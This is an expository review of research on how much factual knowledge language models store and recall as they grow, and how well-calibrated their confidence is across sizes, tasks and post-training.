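Researchers measure this capacity in bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so a birthday takes about 8.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 365 possible days). Li estimates that an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits if it could be any of roughly 500 years.

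*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that language models can store at most two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The estimate comes from controlled training on collections of facts, and it held even when each parameter was stored in eight bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

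*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reuses the method, training models of several sizes on biographies of invented people with random attributes. Because the attributes were random, the models had to memorise them rather than work them out. Each person's biography contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. The paper then calculates how many bits each model reliably stored per parameter.

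In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. They trained models of different sizes on random data, which contain no patterns to learn. The figure therefore measures raw memorisation and may overstate how many facts a model can learn from ordinary sentences.

Suppose a model has one billion parameters and each fact takes 50 bits, about as much as one of the invented people:

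2 × 1,000,000,000 / 50 = 40 million facts

3.6 × 1,000,000,000 / 50 = 72 million facts

A real model would hold fewer facts, because it needs some of its parameters for language and reasoning. A fact also has to appear often enough in the training data for the model to store it. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

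Li argues that better training can fit reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but not facts like a founding year, which cannot be deduced from other facts. This would explain why SimpleQA scores have hardly risen over time for models of a given size.

### Which errors a larger model can remove

The singleton rate depends on the training data and the kind of fact, while storage depends on the model. Suppose the training text repeats 100 million 50-bit facts many times, and users also ask about facts the text never mentions. A model with one billion parameters can store at most 40 to 72 million of the repeated facts. With three billion parameters, the limit rises to 120 to 216 million, enough for all of them. Tripling the size could remove many errors on the repeated facts, but going on to 30 billion parameters would provide more storage than these facts take up. Adding parameters would not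 supply the facts missing from the text.

More training text can supply some of them, so the two main forms of scale affect different limits. But it also adds new facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, a constant share of items appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. For such facts, the error floor may barely fall however much text developers add. For national capitals, which the training text repeats many times, the singleton rate is already close to zero.

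At either limit, a model can guess or abstain, and developers can change how readily it abstains without changing its size. Kalai and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its own two answers, and the system abstained if they were inconsistent. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This check was added outside the model, but post-training can teach a model to abstain by itself.

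## Experiments on factual recall, by model size and by how common the fact is

If a model can store only some of the facts in its training text, larger models should recall more of them, and models should recall common facts more often than rare ones. Experiments on real models support both predictions. Researchers disagree about whether models never stored the facts they get wrong, or stored them but cannot retrieve them.

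### Earlier results

In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and found that the largest models generally scored lowest for truthfulness. Larger base models were better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes. The test's design added to the effect. It counted vague answers as truthful, and smaller models gave more of them. The researchers had also chosen many of the questions because GPT-3, then the leading model, got them wrong.

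Post-training changed this. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Later scores on the multiple-choice version are hard to interpret unless evaluators shuffled the options, because of the flaw Shen found.

Findings about rare facts have held up better. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) showed that accuracy on trivia questions closely follows the number of training documents that mention the relevant people or things. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that models recall facts reliably only about popular subjects and need to look up the rest. Both results seemed to show a limit on what models can store. Newer studies confirm the pattern, but one disputes that explanation.

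### A formula for recalling references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and frequency in a single formula. In each of 38 runs, they asked a model to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They ran some models twice, once with thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer) and once without. The topics ranged from "Energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex index of scholarly literature, to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. The models produced 8,913 references.

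An automatic service called SourceVerify compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real records. Each matching detail adds its full weight to the score, and each contradicted detail subtracts the same amount. Details the service cannot confirm add nothing, and details the model left out are ignored. A reference with the right title and authors, the wrong year, an unconfirmed journal and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 − 0.15)/(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.40. Smith and colleagues then multiplied this score by a relevance rating from another language model to get a recall quality between 0 and 1.

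Four people checked 288 of the references. SourceVerify never accepted one that they considered fake, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones, all of which contained some mistake. One of the researchers co-founded the service, and the paper excludes that person's ratings from these figures.

The formula comes from 16 dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. They belong to four families and have between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

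quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)))

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic. The formula predicts these scores:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

This is the Rasch curve, with model size in place of ability and scarcity of literature in place of difficulty, so the predicted gains differ between topics even without an interaction between size and scarcity. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters helps more on the common topic (a predicted gain of 0.32, against 0.18 on the rare one), while going from 70 to 405 billion helps slightly more on the rare topic (0.26 against 0.23).

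In the middle of its range, the curve is close to a straight line:

quality ≈ m × log₁₀P + n × log₁₀S + constant

Here m, the gain from ten times as many parameters, is 0.22 for the Llama family, and n, the gain from ten times as much literature, is 0.08 across all four families. A Llama model with 80 billion parameters should score about 0.22 higher than one with 8 billion. To get the same gain from a change of topic, the new topic would need about 630 times as much literature (10^(0.224/0.080)). The approximation fails near 0 and 1, where the curve flattens.

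Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size accounts for 42 percentage points and topic adds 18. Smith and colleagues report that size alone explains 74% to 94% within single families, but those figures are not comparable with the 60% because they use each model's average over all 24 topics, which removes the variation between topics. The matching figure for all 16 models is 79%, so looking within one family improves the fit much less than a comparison with 60% suggests. Two of the families have only three models each, and a line usually fits three points well.

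Much of the remaining variation in scores is due to training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, while Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Of two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the older scored 0.61 and the newer 0.45. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came close to a perfect score on the AIME mathematics test, scored only 0.14 here, less than half the score of Llama 3.1 8B.

Larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

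The number of works on a topic is a rough substitute for frequency in the training text, which Smith and colleagues could not see. It also mixes two effects, because a topic with more literature has both more text about each famous paper and more famous papers to choose from. The models picked their own references, so they could list the ones they remembered best. A high score on "Health" shows that a model knows ten health papers, but it is little evidence of how well the model knows the other 8.5 million works.

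The published margins of error are too narrow because they assume the 384 combinations are independent, when each model appears in 24 of them. The study tested only one kind of fact, with one English prompt. It also cannot prove that higher frequency improves recall, because nobody varied the training text.

Predictions beyond the tested sizes are especially uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 80 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula.

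### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks the fact or because it fails to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these causes with WikiProfile, a set of ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

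To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model succeeded at either task.

The recall test used four questions, asked without the passage. Two were direct (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two were reversed (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). A model had to pass all four, with or without thinking. It answered each question eight times and passed that question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

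The table shows six of the 13 models. All columns except the last are percentages of all the facts.

| Model | Stored | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled | Recalled without thinking, as a share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 1% | 1% | 13% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43% | 10% | 4% | 29% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 24% | 7% | 33% | 37% |
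| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% | 74% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall some of those stored facts, amounting to 26% to 34% of all facts. (The paper also gives this range as 25% to 33%, but its detailed results support the higher figures.) Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, is now the main obstacle for leading models on facts like these.

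The scoring rules account for part of the gap, because a model needs to pass only one of two storage tests but all four recall tests. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would appear to store 99% of facts but recall only 66%. Tests about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it is still visible in GPT-5's results. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of its stored facts and both reversed questions for 74%, but all four for only 65%. Even without the reversed questions, a gap remains, since GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of its stored facts.

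Calderon and colleagues also argue that making a model larger improves storage but not necessarily recall. From Gemma 3 1B to 27B, storage failures fell from 85% of facts to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only have a recall failure on a fact that it has stored, and the largest Gemma had stored five times as many facts as the smallest. As a share of stored facts, recall without thinking rose from 6% to 47%. Size therefore went with better recall as well as better storage. (Some of the 1B model's "stored" facts may be lucky guesses from the passage, which would make its recall look worse than it is.)

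Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. Among stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the common ones and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. Calderon and colleagues infer that a fact's rarity mainly harms recall.

Measured in percentage points, rarity affects recall more than storage, and most of the model's errors on rare facts are recall failures. But storage is so close to 100% that it can't vary much. Storage failures were 11 times as common for rare facts as for common ones, while recall failures were 2.4 times as common. The first ratio is imprecise because only two of about 430 common facts (0.5%) were not stored, but it gives no reason to think that rarity no longer affects storage.

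Reversed questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. But when the models chose from four options, the difference disappeared, and nine models did better on the reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the link in both directions but have difficulty producing the answer when the question is reversed.

A simpler explanation is that the options turn a reversed question into a direct one. If "Oasis" is on the list, the model can start from the band and check whether the Boardwalk fits, so it needs to have stored the link in only one direction. Either way, the model has stored the fact, and a test that accepts only free-form answers would miss it.

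### What thinking adds

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weak. Among models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not otherwise recall, and less than 20% of the facts that they had not stored. These rates leave out facts that a model answered correctly without thinking but incorrectly with it, so the net benefit is somewhat smaller. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for common ones.

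Recalling these facts doesn't require reasoning in the ordinary sense, so the benefit of reasoning needs another explanation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two causes by altering the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first is that extra computation helps even when the text is meaningless. When they replaced the reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, compared with 27.9% for normal reasoning. Adding filler beyond about 2,000 tokens gave no further benefit, and filler never fully matched real reasoning.

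Second, recalling related facts makes the answer easier to find. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning turned off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of similar length. For example, it correctly named the tenth king of Nepal once it had a list of the first nine.

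The intermediate facts can be false too. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right in 41% of cases where all the intermediate facts were correct and in 26% of cases where at least one was wrong. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the intermediate facts and the final answer. A smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

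Thinking does not help every model or task. Li compared 30 models with and without it on a set of obscure factual questions. Thinking raised accuracy for 18 of them. Across all 30, the change averaged +2.3 points and ranged from −11 to +17. Li attributes most of the losses to models declining to answer more often.

In the reference test, thinking raised Qwen3 8B's score from 0.05 to 0.11 but lowered Qwen3 32B's from 0.29 to 0.21. On SimpleQA Verified, however, Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking helped the same 32B model. Listing ten references is a different task from answering one question, and no experiment has yet shown which part of that difference explains the opposite results.

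### Whether newer small models catch up

Li's questions come from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which tests whether a model's size can be estimated from its accuracy on rare facts. The 1,400 questions are divided into seven tiers of difficulty and cover subjects such as the founding years of museums and the specialities of little-known computer scientists. Li later excluded 89 as faulty. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation.

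Ten times as many parameters added 7 points on the easiest tier of questions, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest. An S-shaped curve would produce this pattern, but Li's method of building the tiers also favours it. Li used six models of increasing strength and put each question in the tier of the weakest model that answered it correctly. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker model answered correctly and a stronger one missed. Many of those were probably ambiguous, but dropping them also removed real cases in which the larger model knew less, so the 91% may overstate how closely knowledge follows size.

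Li estimates a closed model's size as the number of parameters at which an open model would be expected to get the same score. Small differences in score therefore become large differences in estimated size. At 16 points per tenfold increase in parameters, a model that scores 8 points higher appears to be about three times as large.

*Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) showed that these estimates of model size are fragile. The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Its scoring penalized wrong answers, but the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. About 9% of the questions also had ambiguous or incorrect reference answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to 1.5 trillion.

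Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty and estimates 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method also introduces error by counting refusals as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on the fifth tier it declined 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model.

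The result about newer models is much sturdier. One estimate for reasoning tests, known as the Densing Law, is that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. If that applied to rare facts, accuracy at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 points a month:

14.9 points per tenfold increase × log₁₀(2) / 3.5 months ≈ 1.3 points per month

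Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a rise of 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Sturb and LawrenceC had already tested the same claim in the first version by controlling for developer and model family, leaving out thinking models, and removing the models used to sort the questions. The trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero each time.

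Slow progress remains possible, since the top of Li's interval is about 4 points a year, the gain expected from 1.8 times as many parameters. If newer open models decline to answer more often, as some closed ones do, their scores would also understate how much they can recall. But small models have clearly not caught up on rare facts nearly as fast as they have on reasoning.

In Li's sample of mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge, while active parameters explained 41%. Smith and colleagues' results also follow total parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the active counts in Li's sample cover a narrow range, which makes the link between active parameters and knowledge look weaker. When they predicted a model's size instead, the typical error was only 13% larger for active parameters than for total parameters.

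### Whether the findings conflict

In studies that measure different things, Smith and colleagues link factual recall to model size and to how common a fact is, while Calderon and colleagues say that leading models already store nearly all the facts in their test.

| | Smith and colleagues | Calderon and colleagues | Li |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | List ten references on a topic | Answer questions about Wikipedia facts, with and without the original passage | Answer single questions, from easy to very obscure |
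| Models | 38 runs; 16 dense models in the main fit | 13 models from five families | 93 open models in the main fit |
| Measure of how common a fact is | Works on the topic | Views of the Wikipedia page | Tiers based on which models know the answer |
| Separates storage from recall | No | Yes | No |
| Gain from ten times as many parameters | 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Llama) | 25 points (Gemma 3, recall without thinking) | 16 points |

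All three studies show that larger models recall much more without help, but their scoring differs too much for the figures in the last row to be compared directly. The studies by Li and by Smith and colleagues measure only the final answer, which requires both storage and recall, so neither can show whether storage or recall failed when an answer is wrong.

The storage figure of 95% to 98% applies to a favourable set of facts, all from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers almost certainly include in the training text. In Li's hardest tier, the best models answered only about a quarter of the questions. They may have stored some of the missing answers without being able to recall them, but nobody has given them a passage that might prompt recall. Running the storage test on Smith and colleagues' rare references would show whether the two results really differ.

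How common a fact is depends on more than the fame of its subject. For the most prominent institutions and places in Li's data, models gave the right name in 73% of cases but the right founding year in only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Texts that mention a famous bridge nearly always name it but seldom say when it opened. Page views and counts of works on a topic don't capture this difference, so a fact's own frequency may affect recall more than either study suggests.

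The studies disagree about what a larger model would add. Calderon and colleagues expect future gains to come less from size than from better use of what models already store. Smith and colleagues suggest that models store facts in overlapping patterns that interfere with each other, and that more parameters reduce the interference. If so, interference can keep a model from recalling a weakly stored fact, and a larger model would recall it more easily. The Gemma results fit this account, because the models recalled a larger share of their stored facts with every increase in size. But the results do not prove it, since the larger Gemma models may also have had more training.

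## Experiments on calibration, by model size, task and training stage

Larger models recall more facts but still get many wrong, so users need the models' confidence to show which answers to doubt. Since 2017, some researchers have found that calibration gets worse with size, others that it gets better, and others that size makes no difference. Their results differ mostly because they measured different kinds of confidence, on different tasks and at different stages of training.

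### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2021

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an old 5-layer image classifier with a new 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The new one was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy.

They then varied one part of the design at a time. Adding layers and widening each layer both raised the expected calibration error (ECE). Weakening weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also raised the ECE in a network of fixed size.

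Guo and colleagues propose an explanation based on the training loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right category. Once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. A large network can do this more easily, and it is then just as confident about new pictures, some of which it gets wrong. In one training run, the loss on new pictures rose while the error rate on them fell from 29% to 27%, so developers who cared only about accuracy had a reason to keep training.

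Temperature scaling, a simple correction, removed much of the miscalibration. It divides the raw scores behind a network's probabilities by a constant, T. The researchers choose T using separate examples. With two possible outcomes, T = 2 turns a confidence of 90% into 75%, and 99% into 91%. The predicted category stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

By 2021, newer designs had weakened the link between size and overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling but made fewer mistakes. When the test images differed from the training images, for example because they were blurred, larger models were better calibrated.

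At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models, which use an older design. Neither changing the size of a BiT model nor giving it more training data closed the gap. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one BiT model that had first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures. After temperature scaling, these versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. The researchers suggest that architecture is a major influence on calibration, although the two families also differ in how they were trained.

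Researchers can also disagree about the calibration of a single model. Minderer and colleagues judged CLIP, which matches pictures with text, to be well calibrated for its accuracy. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) cites a study by LeVine and colleagues that found CLIP miscalibrated. Both groups tested CLIP without further training on the categories, but Minderer and colleagues took its accuracy into account, which may explain the difference.

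### Language models that choose a letter

The first detailed results for large language models were more encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four Anthropic base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. All four were trained on 850 billion tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of parameter count unusually well. The models answered multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and each model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose.

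On the BIG-Bench collection of tasks, larger models were better calibrated. Calibration also improved when the prompt included solved examples, and got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the answer options. Larger models were also generally better at judging their own open-ended answers, which the researchers measured with P(True).

Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable link between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. A model could be well calibrated on a task where it scored poorly, because it gave a low probability to the answer letters it chose.

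*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) also found that GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At about the same confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but differences in the two models' training, as well as their size, may explain the gap.

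OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions, but that post-training it into an assistant made its calibration worse. Model size cannot explain the change, because post-training adds no parameters. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that models trained on human feedback appeared miscalibrated, but a single temperature adjustment corrected most of the miscalibration on several tests.

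### Why predicting text should calibrate answers

The letter of a multiple-choice option is a single token, so a model that predicts tokens well should give it a sensible probability. It is less obvious why the same training would calibrate answers that can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues measure confidence in such answers as the share of 50 sampled replies that have the most common meaning, and they offer a three-step explanation.

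1. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Making every wording of its favoured answer slightly less likely would reduce its loss. With two possible answers, moving from 70% to 60% cuts the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help.
2. Training searches for changes that reduce the loss. A well-trained base model should therefore have no easy improvements left.
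3. The adjustment is easy only if the model has information about its own answer before it writes the first word. To make every wording of "Paris" less likely, it may have to lower the probability of "It's" as well as "Paris", and only on questions where it is 70% confident. The researchers prove that a small addition to the network could do this if the information is available.

The researchers fully prove only the first step. They prove weaker versions of the other two and rely on experiments for the rest. The argument requires a model to predict how likely it is to give each answer, but not which answer is right. Model size is not part of the argument. A small model that is right 10% of the time can be well calibrated if its answers are varied enough.

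Nakkiran and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and asked the models to answer with a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Every prompt included five solved examples.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate models were not better calibrated. The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details, so this part of the study does not separate the effect of parameter count from that of training data.

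They also checked the third step directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 models, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's answers to school mathematics problems from the questions alone. The models were better calibrated where the add-on predicted their answers well.

### What post-training and step-by-step reasoning change

The argument gives no reason to expect models to be calibrated after training that rewards something other than matching text. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many assistants were miscalibrated, and that most of those were overconfident.

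The cleanest comparison used three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The first was the base model, and the second had also trained on examples of good answers. The third had then gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better. This fits the argument, because training on examples still rewards a model for predicting text. But the comparison covers only one model family at one size, and DPO is an alternative to reinforcement learning, not a form of it. The evidence that reinforcement learning itself harms calibration comes from the wider, less controlled comparison of assistants with base models.

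Models also became poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step. A model usually cannot predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it, so the third step of the argument fails. Base models that were well calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they reasoned first. Assistants that reasoned were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. The size and direction of the error therefore depended on training, the difficulty of the task and whether the model reasoned before answering.

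Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, including LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, before and after the fine-tuning that turned them into assistants. After fine-tuning, the models' accuracy and average confidence rose, and calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened. LLaVA's fine-tuning consisted of example answers, and the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues does not predict that this kind of training harms calibration.

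### Confidence that models state as a number

Stated confidence can seem to become better calibrated with size while hardly changing. Shen asked eleven assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA. The table shows the Qwen2.5 family. (An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.)

| Parameters | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
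|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.52 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.48 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.49 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.50 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.55 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.54 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.58 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.66 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.63 |

ECE falls greatly as the models grow, but their stated confidence stays high, with a median between 80% and 100% for every model and task. Average confidence cannot exceed accuracy plus ECE, so the table also gives an upper limit on average confidence. On TruthfulQA, this limit is 86% for the smallest model and 91% for the largest, while accuracy rises by 56 points. ECE falls because accuracy rises toward a level of confidence that was already high in the smallest models.

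The difference between the tasks is also mainly due to accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model looks well calibrated on ARC, with an ECE of 0.043, and overconfident on TruthfulQA, with an ECE of 0.211. Its ECE is 17 points higher on TruthfulQA, and its accuracy is 19 points lower.

Discrimination was weak throughout. AUROC was close to 0.5 for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and never rose above 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was only 0.51, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the other 11%. The Qwen models improved somewhat with size on both tasks, but the largest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, reached only 0.54 on one and 0.52 on the other.

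For these TruthfulQA results, Shen shuffled the answer options because the correct one had always come first. Without the shuffle, a weak model could have looked both accurate and well calibrated. For example, a model that always picked the first option with 90% confidence would have had an ECE of 0.10. After the shuffle, the same behaviour would give an ECE of 0.65.

Shen also fitted temperature corrections to see whether models or tasks share a pattern of miscalibration. A single temperature for all models and tasks left an average ECE of 0.157. A separate temperature for each task left 0.155, and one for each combination of model and task left 0.072. These averages exclude eight of the 22 combinations, where no temperature could work. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error. But Shen did not try one temperature per model, so the improvement could come from the model alone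 or from its interaction with the task. One example suggests that the task matters too, since the best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

A change of task affects other kinds of confidence differently. Xia and colleagues compared ten methods on eleven models, whose known sizes range from 7 to 123 billion parameters. The table shows results for four of the methods, averaged across the models. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA includes many questions about obscure subjects.

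| Confidence | SciQ ECE | PopQA ECE | SciQ AUROC | PopQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Probe that reads only the question | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Stated confidence has four times as high an ECE on PopQA as on SciQ, but almost the same AUROC on both. The probe stays well calibrated on both, partly because it was trained on examples from these datasets. Xia and colleagues pooled the methods and found that calibration improved less with model size than in earlier studies, many of which had examined only one or two kinds of confidence.

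### Calibration over long texts

A model can also be calibrated or miscalibrated as a writer of long texts. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two averages. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about each token as it writes its own text. Log loss measures how badly it predicts each token of human text. In a calibrated model, the two are equal:

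calibration error = |entropy − log loss|

If entropy is too high, the model's text becomes incoherent, and if it is too low, the text becomes repetitive.

Base models tend to have too much entropy, and the excess grows as a text gets longer. In training, a model always continues human text, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output. One odd token makes the context unfamiliar, so the model is less certain about the next token, and the errors build up.

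Cao and colleagues measured this in four families of base models, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, as they continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and computer programs. They fitted a power law to each family:

calibration error ∝ (number of parameters)^b

A negative b means the error falls as models grow. The table compares the approximate fitted values with those a simple theory predicts.

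| Text | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.0 | −0.13 | +0.09 |
| Stories | 0.0 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Programs | −0.2 | −0.35 | −0.33 |

In the newer families, models with ten times as many parameters had about 26% less error on ordinary text and 55% less on programs. Halving the error would take about 200 times as many parameters for text, but only about seven times for programs. In the older families, size made almost no difference on text.

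The theory applies the idea behind the singleton rate for facts to tokens, assuming that a model goes wrong when it writes a token that it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the token ranked r is proportional to 1/r^α, the share of such tokens scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training examples. For programs, α is 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33. For ordinary text, α is close to 1 and the exponent is close to 0, because more data keep bringing in new rare tokens. The exponent for Wikipedia is positive because its α is 0.918. The formula strictly requires α to be above 1, so this value is best read as a prediction of almost no improvement.

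The agreement with theory is suggestive, but it rests on only three kinds of text. The formula also describes growth in training data, while the experiment compared models by parameter count. The Pythia models all trained on the same text, so their training data did not grow. Cao and colleagues suspect, but could not test, that the newer families improve faster because their developers finished training on cleaner and less varied text.

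Turning these models into assistants lowered their entropy. In the largest models it ended up too low, although this pattern varied between model families. Log loss also rose, which means the assistants covered less of the variety in human writing. Lowering the temperature when sampling text raised log loss too. The researchers prove that the error can in principle be corrected without raising log loss, but their procedure is too slow to use.

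### Three models at equal accuracy

Because more accurate models tend to have lower calibration errors, a fair test of the effect of size should compare models with the same accuracy. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-4 (14B). They trained a probe for each model to predict whether its answers were right. Then, from the hard multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, they kept only the questions that all three models got right (780) or all three got wrong (656), which gave every model an accuracy of 54.3%.

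On these questions, the Brier score (where lower is better) got worse with each increase in size. On the full test the order was reversed, with Phi-4 scoring best and Llama worst, but Phi-4 also answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 37% for Llama.

Hager and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be less well calibrated once accuracy is held equal, but three models are very weak evidence for this. Three scores can fall in six orders, so even if size had no effect, calibration would get steadily worse with size one time in six. The models also come from three developers and differ in design and training, and the largest has less than twice as many parameters as the smallest. The selection of questions is also unusual and, as the researchers note, probably favours very easy or very hard ones.

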